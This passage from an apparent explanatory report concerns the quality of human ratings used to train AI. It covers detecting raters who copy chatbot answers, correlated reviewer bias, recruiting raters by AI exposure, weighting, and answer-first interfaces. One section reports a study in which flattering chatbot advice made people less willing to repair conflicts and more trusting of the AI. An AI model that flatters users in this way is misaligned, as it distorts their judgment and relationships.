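An AUC of 0.85 is also too low to justify accusing individual raters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters copy and the other 900 are careful, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If the developer sets the cutoff so that it catches 5% of careful raters, it will flag 45 careful raters and about 43 copiers, so just over half of the flagged raters would be innocent.

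### Who would escape, and who would look guilty

All five models are now old, and the simulated copiers were unusually easy to detect because they copied every item. If the careful rater in the example had copied a random 30% of items, the expected score would have dropped from 0.33 to 0.23. Many careful people with slightly unusual opinions would score that low.

The developer also has to guess which AI the raters use. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score with each likely model's labels and keeping the lowest. This worked when copiers chose between two models and the developer had labels from both. A model missing from the developer's list is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that copiers who all use different models will stand out as outliers, but that is less reassuring now because leading models make many of the same mistakes. Chatbots that adapt to each user could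 also make copying harder to detect by giving different raters different verdicts.

Raters who blend their own view with the AI's are even harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which raters answer "no" only if both they and the AI would say "no". For one choice of numbers, blending earns 0.64 and honest reporting earns 0.56. They call such strategies complex and impractical, but that seems wrong for moral ratings, where blending is probably the most natural way to use a chatbot. For example, a rater might read both thank-you notes, lean slightly towards the lie, ask the chatbot for a second opinion and switch. A rater who does this only on close calls may look exceptionally good.

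A rater who sincerely agrees with the AI on every item gives the same answers as one who copies it and also scores zero, and no analysis of the answers alone could tell them apart. Raters who sincerely agree include people whose views come from years of chatbot use, who may have consulted nothing during the task.

The method also gives a score of zero to a rater who always picks the honest note because they believe lying is always wrong. This rater contradicts the AI whenever the AI picks the lie, but their answers never change, so they can't track how a colleague's answers vary from item to item. A rater whose moral views are the opposite of the majority's scores even lower. Reversing the careful rater's answers in the table would give a score of −0.33, well below the copier's.

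These problems arise because the method is being used where its assumptions don't hold. It assumes that each item has a true answer and that careful raters' answers are related to the AI's only through that truth. This is a tolerable simplification for toxicity. For the small lie, whether raters agree also depends on whether they share certain values, so the score can't be used to distinguish raters with unusual moral views from those who made little effort.

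### Pay, review or description

Peer prediction began as a way to set pay, but that is the riskiest use of these scores. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) examines raters whose opinions vary by degree but who can report only one of two answers. In that setting, schemes that reward honesty when opinions are only "high" or "low" generally stop rewarding it for raters near the dividing line.

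Suppose raters choose the honest note on 70% of items overall, but split 52 to 48 in its favour on one difficult pair. Under correlated agreement, clicking "honest" on that pair scores 0.52 − 0.70 = −0.18 on average, and clicking "lie" scores 0.48 − 0.30 = +0.18. A rater who slightly prefers the honest note therefore scores higher by clicking "lie". Close moral questions produce many such raters, and a developer who paid by score would teach them to predict the pool's answers.

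Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme in which a trusted evaluator judges a random sample of the items. Raters earn more for agreeing with the evaluator on those items and a flat rate for the rest. They proved that this gives stronger incentives with fewer trusted judgments than combining spot checks with peer prediction, under a condition met by all the applicable peer-prediction schemes they knew of. They also report that it worked in a large class over three years. The scheme suits ratings with a defensible right answer. On the thank-you note, it would pay raters for matching the evaluator's moral views, so flat pay is better there.

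Using the scores to describe a dataset is much safer, because no individual's income depends on the result. A developer could give the same items to two staffing firms and compare the spread of scores, or retrain a reward model without the lowest-scoring tenth of raters and see which conclusions change. This takes little extra work, since AI labels for half the items were enough to beat correlated agreement in most of the tests, and labels for a fifth were sometimes enough. However, developers can't tell from low scores whether a whole pool has moved towards AI opinion. They would need measurements over time.

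A developer can also use scores, together with logs and disclosures, to decide whose work to review. A low score would then lead to a conversation with the rater or a second look at some of their ratings. Principled and minority raters will be overrepresented among the low scorers, so the reviewer should look for evidence of copying and ignore whether the answers seem odd.

### When the reviewers share the bias

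A second review helps only if the reviewer doesn't consult the same chatbot as the first rater. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) analyses quality checks that share a bias with the label they are checking. In its opening example, an annotator prefers the longer of two answers, although the shorter one is better. A reviewer who also likes long answers approves the label, and so does the next. If the developer treats these approvals as independent, each one makes the developer more confident in the wrong label.

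In the model, a check approves a correct label with probability σ(w), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and w is how informative the check is. It approves a wrong label with probability σ(−w), or σ(d − w) if a shared bias of strength d favours that label. When d = 2w, a wrong label favoured by the bias passes as often as a correct label that isn't, so repeating the check doesn't help distinguish them.

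Suppose checks approve 80% of correct labels and, without bias, 20% of wrong ones. A developer who starts at 50% confidence and sees three approvals will be 98.5% confident if they treat the approvals as independent. If there was a 30% chance from the start that a bias with d = 2w favours the label, the justified confidence is 80%. As more checks come in, with about 80% approving, the justified confidence settles at 70%.

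Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that, under some conditions, a method that assumes independence has a constant error rate however many judges it combines, even though each judge is better than chance.

JABER, the system Yang and colleagues built, tracks the probability of each combination of whether the label is right and whether the bias is active. It then chooses the sensible next step that uses the fewest resources: accept the label, check it again, get a new label, send it to an arbiter or leave it unresolved. A new label can help where another check can't, if the bias affects labeling and checking differently.

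Yang and colleagues tested this on 40 factual claims, eight of which started with a wrong label. AI models did all the checking, and the cheaper ones saw a background note that was sometimes misleading. The arbiter looked up its own evidence without seeing the note. One claim falsely stated that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The note gave the date as 22 September, and both a check and a new label followed it. JABER estimated a 76% chance that the wrong label was right, but still sent the claim to the arbiter, which corrected the label.

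JABER got all 40 claims right. A version that assumed independence spent about a third less on checks and got one claim wrong. However, a plan with the same bias model but a fixed order of checks matched JABER exactly, so choosing each step adaptively didn't help here. With lower penalties for errors and unresolved claims, JABER cost 19% more than a simpler version that tracked correctness and bias separately. JABER also needs good estimates of the bias's strength, which developers will rarely have for human raters.

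The most relevant result for preference labels comes from LLMBar, a set of comparisons with known human preferences. On its deliberately misleading items, follow-up AI judgments supported correct first choices 68.8% of the time and wrong ones 68.5% of the time, so they barely helped identify the wrong choices. Human reviewers who ask a chatbot whether a rater's choice looks right may do little better. If the rater copied the choice from that same chatbot, the reviewers will probably approve it, and the developer will record a copied answer as a checked one. One judgment from a person who works without AI and hasn't seen the original label would be better evidence of what people think than several such approvals.

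## Recruiting raters with different degrees of AI exposure

Everyday chatbot use can shape a rater's views before the task begins, and bans, logs and checks on answer patterns don't prevent or detect this influence. A developer can measure it by hiring people who use AI to different degrees, recording how each of them uses it, and comparing their answers.

Comparing the answers of AI users and non-users is more useful than just mixing the two groups. Suppose everyday AI use has raised users' preference for the honest note by 10 percentage points. In a pool where 90% of raters are users, the average moves by 9 points, and raising the share of non-users from 10% to 30% still leaves a shift of 7 points. But a developer who knows which raters are users can see the gap between the groups and investigate it before training a model on the pooled answers.

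### Measuring exposure

A single question about whether someone uses AI would put a programmer who generates code all day in the same group as a person who asks a chatbot every evening how to handle a quarrel. A developer can ask about five parts of exposure instead:

| Part of exposure | A possible question | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | On how many of the past 14 days did you use an AI chatbot? | Separates daily users from occasional users and non-users |
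| Purpose | Which of these do you use AI for: search, writing, coding, work, study? | Separates people who get opinions or wording from AI from those who get code |
| Models | Which AI assistant do you use most? | Lets the developer compare a rater's answers with that model's |
| Moral or personal advice | In the past month, did you ask an AI how to handle a disagreement, an apology or a favour? | Comes closest to the content of moral ratings |
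| Trust | If an AI disagreed with you about such a matter, how likely would you be to change your mind? | Suggests how readily a rater adopts an AI's view |

Researchers have used versions of several of these questions. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), 647 people reported how many days in the past 14 they had used a chatbot, first for any purpose and then for writing or editing messages to other people. Of these, 45.7% had used one for such messages. The survey in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) let people select every purpose for which they used AI, because someone who uses it only for coding will probably treat a writing assistant differently from someone who writes with AI every day.

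What people use AI for also changes quickly. Harvard University (2025) reported on an analysis of nearly a million ChatGPT messages, which were evenly split between work and personal matters in June 2024. A year later, personal messages made up almost three quarters of those on consumer plans. A separate question should cover using AI for advice, because chatbots tend to flatter. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* in which flattering AI responses made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and more inclined to trust the AI. Someone who often gets such advice may come to see obligations between friends differently.

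People who never use a chatbot still read text that others wrote with one. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI help. The more the AI distorted the writers' image, the more readers trusted the AI-assisted writers and the more persuasive they found the AI writing. Non-users are therefore still exposed to AI, though less than users, so comparing the two groups probably understates AI's total influence.

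### How well self-reports match logs

Most developers will have to rely on what raters say about their own AI use. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. In the public sample, people's estimates of their AI use correlated only moderately with their visits to AI sites.

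Part of the mismatch may come from the logs, which covered one browser and no phone apps. Pew Research Center (2025) acknowledged similar gaps in its browsing study, which could miss work devices and did not cover activity outside web browsers. A person who mostly uses a chatbot through a phone app would look like a non-user in either dataset.

Self-reports of AI use may be more reliable for groups than for individuals. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that the uses students reported broadly agreed with other researchers' analyses of Claude and ChatGPT logs, although those logs came from different people. It also notes that students might under-report uses they consider academically inappropriate. Self-reports are therefore probably good enough to sort a pool into a few broad groups, but not to rank individual raters.

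A developer can use a list experiment to test whether a pool of raters is answering honestly. Each rater reads several statements and reports only how many are true. Some lists include a sensitive statement, such as "I have asked an AI for moral advice", and the difference in average count between lists with and without it estimates the share of raters it applies to. In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues used this method with 1,996 people on Prolific and asked another 504 directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. If the list method gives a much higher figure than the direct question, some people are hiding their use. The method can't identify those people, so a developer can use it to check the screening question but not to replace it.

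### Whether the influence outlasts the use

Recruiting raters by AI exposure makes sense only if AI's influence remains after people stop using it. Experiments on opinions have mostly measured that influence within minutes of use. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and a survey after they finished writing showed that their opinions had shifted.

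Two later experiments with 2,582 people found the same kind of shift, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), so the effect extends to moral questions. But both experiments also surveyed people right after the writing task. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that the team behind the first experiment was still studying how long the effect lasts.

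Experiments on judgments with right answers have tested more directly what happens when the AI is gone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to classify images of fictitious tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. For some participants, a simulated AI suggested an answer, which was always wrong when the cells split 40 to 60. Participants then did the task without help. In an experiment with 199 people on Prolific, error rates on the 40/60 images were as follows:

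| | While one group had AI help | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| People who started with AI help | 35% | 18% |
| People who never had AI help | 6% | 5% |

The assisted group also carried the bias over to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In another experiment, errors barely fell once the AI was gone (37% before, 33% after), although most participants had noticed that it made mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three newer experiments in which warnings reduced this effect. But warned participants who had used AI help still made more errors than those who had worked without it.

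Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that the answers people give before seeing an AI's answer can also shift. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and saw a biased AI's answer only after giving their own. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time initially and 61.4% of the time by the last block of trials with the AI. In another task, people underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them, while an accurate algorithm improved their unaided judgments. Exposure can therefore improve or worsen a rater's judgment, and on a moral question a developer may be unable to tell which has happened.

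The longest-running evidence comes from creative work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, had 31 students use ChatGPT for creative tasks on five days while 30 others worked without it. A month later, both groups listed unusual uses for a sponge, this time all without AI. The former ChatGPT users' ideas were slightly more alike (average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the others). The difference needs replication because the study had few students and only one follow-up task.

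*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of creative work and found that people who used AI produced more similar ideas, designs and texts. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the difference at about a third of a standard deviation and describes it as small. A few of the studies tested people on new tasks after they had used AI, and their results suggest that the effect persists. However, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) notes that this part of the analysis is tentative because it rests on so few studies. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) did not find the effect. It randomly allowed or forbade AI while 211 students learned about a technical topic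 and wrote an essay, and the essays of students with access to AI were no more alike than those of students without it.

None of these experiments measured moral judgments weeks after people stopped using AI. Results from creative tasks may not carry over to ratings, because someone who has absorbed a chatbot's ideas for using a sponge can still judge independently which of two thank-you notes is better. A lasting effect on moral ratings is plausible, but a developer who recruits by exposure is paying partly to find out whether it exists.

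### Attitudes to AI and the correction of AI labels

Trust in AI has a clearer link to rating work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. Each person checked ten tables, and the analysis covered the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

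People with less favourable attitudes toward AI caught more of its wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues report that attitudes predicted performance more strongly than demographic factors did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

More than half of the people had not taken the attitude survey, and they performed much like those with favourable attitudes. A pool recruited without regard to attitudes may therefore accept AI suggestions more readily than a developer would expect from a mixed sample of the public.

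The sceptics' advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Distrust helps when four in seven suggestions are wrong, but if only one in twenty were wrong, sceptics could lose more by rejecting correct suggestions than they gain by catching errors. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, and it measured attitudes, which are not the same as exposure, since a heavy user may know a chatbot's faults well. Scepticism does not bring a general skill at handling AI output either: *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports no systematic link between attitudes to AI and the ability to recognise AI-written text.

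Nobody can count wrong suggestions on the thank-you note. A rater who rejects a moral verdict merely because it came from an AI also lets the AI determine their answer, so a pool of only sceptics would not be independent either. A developer should record raters' attitudes to AI and include a range of them in the pool.

### Screening, quotas and weights

A developer can ask the exposure questions in a general survey and invite people to rate later, without revealing which answers qualify. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes this way, a week before what looked like an unrelated task. Only 39% of those invited came back. At that rate, a developer would have to survey about five people for every two raters needed.

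The number of groups should be small, because each needs enough raters for a useful comparison. For moral ratings, three might be enough: non-users, users who don't ask AI for personal advice, and users who do.

The developer can then either set a quota for each group, or hire whoever is available and then weight their answers. Suppose non-users are 30% of the population that the pool should represent, but only 100 of 1,000 raters. A rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool, so each non-user gets a weight of 0.30/0.10 = 3 and each user gets 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.778.

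If 70% of non-users and 45% of users prefer the kind lie, weighting to restore the balance between the groups raises the overall share who prefer it from 47.5% to 52.5%, which changes the majority.

The cost is precision, because a few people now have a large influence on the result. The number of equally weighted raters that would be as precise is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

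which here is 1,000² / (100 × 3² + 900 × 0.778²), or about 692. The developer pays for 1,000 raters and gets the precision of 692. This figure counts only the cost of unequal weights, so if raters share errors or an AI's leaning, the effective number of raters is lower still.

A quota avoids this loss and also makes the comparison between groups more precise. The last column of this table gives the 95% margin of error for the gap between users and non-users on one item with a nearly even split:

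| Non-users among 1,000 raters | Equally weighted raters with the same precision | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | ±31 points |
| 100 | 692 | ±10 points |
| 300 | 1,000 | ±7 points |
| 500 | 862 | ±6 points |

With 100 non-users, a true gap of 10 points on a single item could easily go unnoticed. Hiring 300 mostly solves this, but if only one applicant in ten is a non-user, the developer has to screen about 3,000 people.

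The balance of AI users and non-users matters for each pair of drafts as well as for the whole pool. If three raters judge each pair and 10% of the pool are non-users, random assignment leaves about 73% of pairs without a non-user. Assigning one non-user and two users to each pair keeps the mix close to right, provided the non-users have time to judge that many pairs.

Weighting estimates what the population thinks now, including any effect AI has already had on the opinions of the 70% who use it. To estimate what people would think without AI, a developer must also assume that users would otherwise judge as non-users do.

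### Keeping the groups distinct

Paying non-users a bonus gives users a reason to lie. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are non-users and 5% of the 900 users claim to be non-users. Then 45 of the 145 supposed non-users, or 31%, are users. If those 45 judge like other users, a true gap of 20 points between users and non-users would be measured as about 14. If 12% of users lied, most of the supposed non-users would be users. The subtitle of *Lie for a dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017), which Beck and colleagues cite on misreporting, describes this pattern, in which most screening answers are honest but most study participants are impostors.

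Paying every group equally removes much of the temptation for raters to misreport their AI use. The developer can also repeat the questions about AI use later and look for contradictions. A donated chat history can show that someone uses AI, but an empty one doesn't rule it out, because they may have another account.

Non-users are also becoming scarce. According to the Edison Research figures, only about a third of US adults had gone a week without AI in May 2026. The remaining non-users are probably becoming less typical. If some avoid AI on principle, for example, their answers about honesty may reflect that principle more than their lack of exposure. Developers may eventually have to compare people who ask AI for personal advice with people who use it only for other things.

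Raters' exposure changes after they are hired, partly because of the job. Someone who reads thousands of model responses is heavily exposed to AI text even if they never use a chatbot at home. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, 300 trials were enough to shift people's first answers. A developer can repeat the exposure questions every few months, reclassify raters whose habits have changed, and recruit new non-users. Replacing non-users more often keeps the group less exposed but uses up a scarce supply of them.

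### What a gap between the groups means

Users and non-users differ in more than their use of AI. Suppose 40% of younger people and 70% of older people prefer the kind lie, and AI has not changed anyone's preference. If 80% of non-users are older but only 40% of users are, then 64% of non-users prefer the lie, compared with 52% of users. A developer could mistake this 12-point gap for an effect of AI.

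Matching removes the error by comparing users and non-users of the same age and, in practice, the same education, income and country. But it can only account for characteristics that the developer has measured. Among the students in McKinley's study, AI use was only weakly linked to income and gender, and not significantly linked to age or ethnicity, though students vary little in age. Students who used AI more scored slightly higher on narcissism and psychopathy. Such traits could affect moral judgments directly, so matching on the usual demographics might leave much of the problem in place.

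A developer can also check the direction of the gap against AI reference labels. If exposure matters, users should lean further than non-users towards whichever option the AI prefers, whether that is the honest note or the lie. This test is stronger than simply comparing users with non-users, but it can still mislead. Sourati and colleagues point out that language models tend to express the views of Western, liberal, highly educated men with high incomes. Users who fit that description would agree with the AI even if it had never influenced them.

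Comparing users of different models avoids some of this difficulty, since they probably resemble one another more than they resemble non-users. If users of each model lean towards that model's answers where the models disagree, exposure is a likely explanation. But the models may disagree on few items. Dolan describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which 22 chatbots' answers to creativity tests were much more alike than those of 102 people. If models also share moral views, their users may converge, and a quota for each model would add little diversity.

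Random assignment would give the best evidence. A developer could recruit regular users, have them all judge the same items, and pay a randomly chosen half to avoid AI for a month. Both halves would then judge a new set of items without AI. Contractor and Reyes provide a partial model, because they assigned AI access at random, checked compliance with logs and observers, and tested everyone unaided a week later. Monitoring a month of daily life would be much harder than monitoring an hour in a computer lab. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference on one evenly split item with 80% probability would take about 390 people in each half, although more items would reduce that number.

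If the two halves still judged alike after the month, AI might never have changed their views, or the change might have outlasted the break. Giving a random half of willing non-users a chatbot for a month would show more clearly whether exposure changes moral judgments. The people given chatbots would no longer be non-users afterwards, so the developer would have to replace them in the pool.

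## Asking for a judgment before showing AI output

Recruiting raters by AI exposure deals with the opinions they bring to the job. The developer's interface can also influence them by showing an AI critique, score or suggested label beside the item. A developer can keep that influence out of at least one recorded answer by asking raters to judge the item before the AI output appears.

### The answer-first procedure

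1. The page shows the item and the guidelines, without any AI verdict, critique or highlighting.
2. The rater gives a first answer, a confidence score and a short reason.
3. The page locks all three, so the rater can't edit them later.
4. The page reveals the AI output.
5. The rater keeps the answer or revises it, and gives a reason for any change.
6. The developer stores both answers, the time each took, the AI output and the model version.

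If raters could overwrite their first answers, the developer would have only the final ones and couldn't tell what the AI had changed. The written reason records what a rater was thinking before seeing the AI's arguments.

A developer who wants only unaided judgments can stop after step 3. Showing raters the AI output is worth the extra time only if it may improve their answers or if the developer wants to measure its influence.

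What the page can hold back depends on the task:

| Task | Visible before the first answer | Visible only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a model's moral answer | The user's question | The model's answer and any AI critique of it |
| Comparing two responses | The request and both responses | AI critiques, scores, verdicts and highlighting |
| Checking AI labels | The item and the list of possible labels | The label the AI chose |

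Suppose a model has advised a user to tell a white lie in a thank-you note. The developer can ask raters whether they would tell the lie themselves before having them read and judge the model's advice. A rater who has just written that lying is wrong may feel obliged to give the advice a lower rating, so it helps to ask separately whether the advice is reasonable and whether the rater agrees with it.

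Raters who compare two AI-written responses have to read both before they answer, and a persuasive argument for honesty in either one can sway them. Their first answer is therefore free of AI verdicts on the comparison, but not of all AI influence.

This procedure adds the most work when raters are checking AI labels, because they have to label each item from scratch and lose most of the time the AI was meant to save. But visible suggestions can double the share of AI labels that raters endorse, as they did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. As a compromise, a developer could hide the AI's labels on a random sample of items and use that sample to estimate how much of the agreement on the other items comes from the suggestions.

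### Experiments on who answers first

Researchers studied how to present algorithmic advice before chatbots became common. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Green and Chen (2019) among studies in which how well people did with an algorithm depended on details such as how it presented its advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", interface features that make people think before they accept advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews this line of work. Some versions ask people to answer first and then update, some make them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and some show the advice only on request. Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow bad advice, but they also trusted the system less.

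Answering first can also make people less likely to use good advice. Le and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues in which radiologists reviewed X-rays. Those who answered before seeing the AI's finding were slower and less confident than those who saw it first, and they made less use of the AI even though it was more accurate than they were. This is a serious drawback in a hospital, but it matters less to an AI developer, who can get the AI's answer without going through the rater.

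In an earlier experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), crowdworkers predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw an algorithm's prediction together with the defendant's profile, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data with a method that separates two kinds of mistake. It calls the damage from following the AI too often or too rarely reliance loss, and the damage from following it on the wrong questions discrimination loss. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on six. Someone who follows the AI on exactly those six gets all ten right. Someone who follows it on six questions picked at random gets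 about five right, despite following it just as often.

People who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first brought their overall use of the algorithm closer to the ideal level, but it didn't help them recognise when the algorithm was wrong. A developer therefore shouldn't expect revised answers to filter out an AI's mistakes just because raters answered first.

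*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment on the order in which people see AI text and human text. The researchers asked 278 people on Prolific to rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as if buying them for a friend. Everyone first gave a rating based on the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, rated the product again, read four of the reviews and gave a final rating. The other half read the reviews before the summary. The researchers wrote a favourable and an unfavourable version of each summary by reversing its judgments.

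The summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points towards its verdict on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Unfavourable summaries influenced attitudes much more than favourable ones, moving them by about 1.5 points when they came before the reviews.

Everyone in the experiment had already given a rating, so it didn't test whether answering first helps. It does suggest that a first answer does little to keep the next one from shifting, because people who had rated a product from a short description still moved by almost a full point. People who had read the reviews moved less. Raters should therefore see all the relevant material before any AI output, and an AI summary shouldn't replace a long document they are judging. The size of the effect may not carry over to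 moral questions, since people probably have firmer views on those than on products like garbage bags.

People also misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had changed their opinions more. A developer who only asks raters whether the AI changed their minds will miss some of its influence, which is a good reason to store raters' answers from both before and after they see the AI output.

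### How far people move after the reveal

Experts who have already committed to an answer can still give the AI's answer about as much weight as their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.5, so a pathologist who first estimated 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 50% would typically end at about 40%. This happened whether the advice made the estimate better or worse, and the AI had more influence under time pressure.

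If raters gave an AI answer as much weight as their own, their revised answers would lose most of their independence. Suppose 100 raters with independent errors each move halfway to the same AI answer, and the AI's errors are as large as a person's but unrelated to theirs. The average of their revised answers is then only about as precise as the average of 4 independent raters. Any consistent bias in the AI also shifts the average by half the size of that bias. If the developer has kept the raters' first answers, the average of those is still as precise as that of 100 independent raters.

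Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles and recorded an answer and a confidence score at three points:

| | Before AI | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

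Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, while seeing the explanation only made them more confident. They were still far less accurate than the AI, which the researchers had told them was right about 76% of the time. For questions with right answers, a developer can often get more accurate results by using a formula to combine people's first answers with the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites earlier research in which simple averages or majority votes usually beat people's own choices among pieces of advice.

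Tsuchiya and Baba also asked 348 participants to make predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and then to give a final answer after seeing predictions from one, three or five AI models. When the AIs agreed with one another, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. A developer could therefore include a dissenting answer when showing raters the AI output, especially since chatbots share many mistakes and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The pressure to conform may work differently on moral questions, because raters have less reason to treat agreement among AIs as a sign of accuracy.

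### PrivacyAlign

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used the answer-first procedure for a judgment that depends on social norms. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on Prolific, who compared pairs of messages that AI agents had drafted for a user. One pair was for an aid worker who wanted to email a logistics officer a list of households needing extra rations. One draft gives names, family sizes and registration numbers. The other adds medical notes, including signs of malnutrition in the children.

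The annotators marked whether each draft leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, chose the better draft, and explained their choice in at least 12 words. After submitting these answers, they saw an AI-written comparison and could revise any of them. The comparison listed the information in each draft and noted what appeared in only one. Tamber and colleagues instructed the AI not to judge privacy or relevance. They also warned annotators on the page that the comparison might be wrong and encouraged them to disagree with it.

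Revealing a list is sensible because it can help a tired reader notice a detail buried in a long email, and it contains no verdict to copy. It can still influence the judgment. In one example, a mother's job loss and money troubles were listed as a separate entry, which may have made them look more like a leak. The page also asked annotators to consider whether they had missed anything, which encourages them to revise their judgments.

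Tamber and colleagues don't report, in the main text or appendices, how many annotators revised their answers or in which direction. They describe each annotation as one preference with one set of labels and one explanation, so they apparently trained on the answers given after the reveal. Pairs of annotators agreed on the better draft 78.1% of the time, but without the first answers, readers can't tell whether the AI's list contributed to that agreement. Publishing both answers would have taken little effort and made PrivacyAlign the best available evidence on how a neutral-looking AI comparison affects judgments about norms.

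Tamber and colleagues also filtered the cases the pool judged, keeping a pair of drafts only if three AI models all agreed that at least one draft leaked information and most agreed on which draft was better. The annotators therefore saw few cases that divided the models, where human judgment would have added most.

### Reading a revision

For questions with right answers, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes when a person and an AI disagree and one of them is right:

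- **Correct self-reliance:** the person was right and keeps the answer.
- **Over-reliance:** the person was right and switches to the AI's wrong answer.
- **Correct AI reliance:** the person was wrong and switches to the AI's right answer.
- **Incorrect self-reliance:** the person was wrong and keeps the answer.

If the first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person would have relied on it.

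Whether to tell a small lie has no right answer, so a developer can observe only which raters switched. Suppose 55 of 100 raters first choose the note with the kind lie, and all 100 then see an AI critique that favours honesty. Twenty of the 55 switch to the honest note, and 2 of the other 45 switch to the lie. The lie's share falls from 55% to 37%, so most raters now choose the honest note. Of the raters who initially disagreed with the AI, 36% adopted its choice.

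Some of the 20 raters who switched after seeing the critique might have switched anyway on a second look. To estimate how many, the developer can ask a random group of raters to reconsider without showing them anything new. If 5 of 55 switch in that group, the critique probably accounts for about 15 of the 20 switches.

The critique may have persuaded some of those 15 raters, while others may have deferred to it. It may also have corrected some by pointing out something they had overlooked and could check, such as a line in one note promising to hang the painting in the living room.

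A rater's stated reason for switching is some evidence of whether they deferred to the AI. A rater who switched to correct a mistake should be able to name a detail that someone else can find in the draft, and one who was persuaded should be able to state the argument in their own words. A reason that repeats the AI's phrases suggests deference. But people can also invent reasons after the fact, and participants in Wang and colleagues' study often misjudged what had influenced them. Experiments that compare the effect of an AI verdict alone with that of a verdict accompanied by reasons are better evidence than raters' own accounts.

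Confidence scores also don't show whether people who switch to an AI's answer were persuaded by it or deferred to it. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in the first answer. At that rate, a person with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. This pattern fits both explanations, because unsure people are easier to persuade and more likely to defer.

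Whether an explanation improves judgment seems to depend on whether people can check it. Explanations didn't help with the visual puzzles, but they did help when Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test. People got 48.5% right when they saw only an AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw a written AI explanation. With the explanation, they recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% without it. An argument about white lies is closer to these verbal questions than to a visual puzzle, though a rater can't check a moral conclusion the way they can check a deduction.

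The developer can also make deference harder by leaving out the AI's verdict. Le and colleagues asked people on Prolific to predict whether house prices were low, medium or high. People who saw the evidence for and against every price range, without a recommendation, were more accurate than people who saw an AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. They also repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes but missed slightly more of its correct predictions. For the thank-you note, the developer could show raters a short list of considerations on each side.

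The developer then has to choose which answer to train on:

| Purpose | Answer to use |
|---|---|
| Learning what a community thinks without AI help | First answer |
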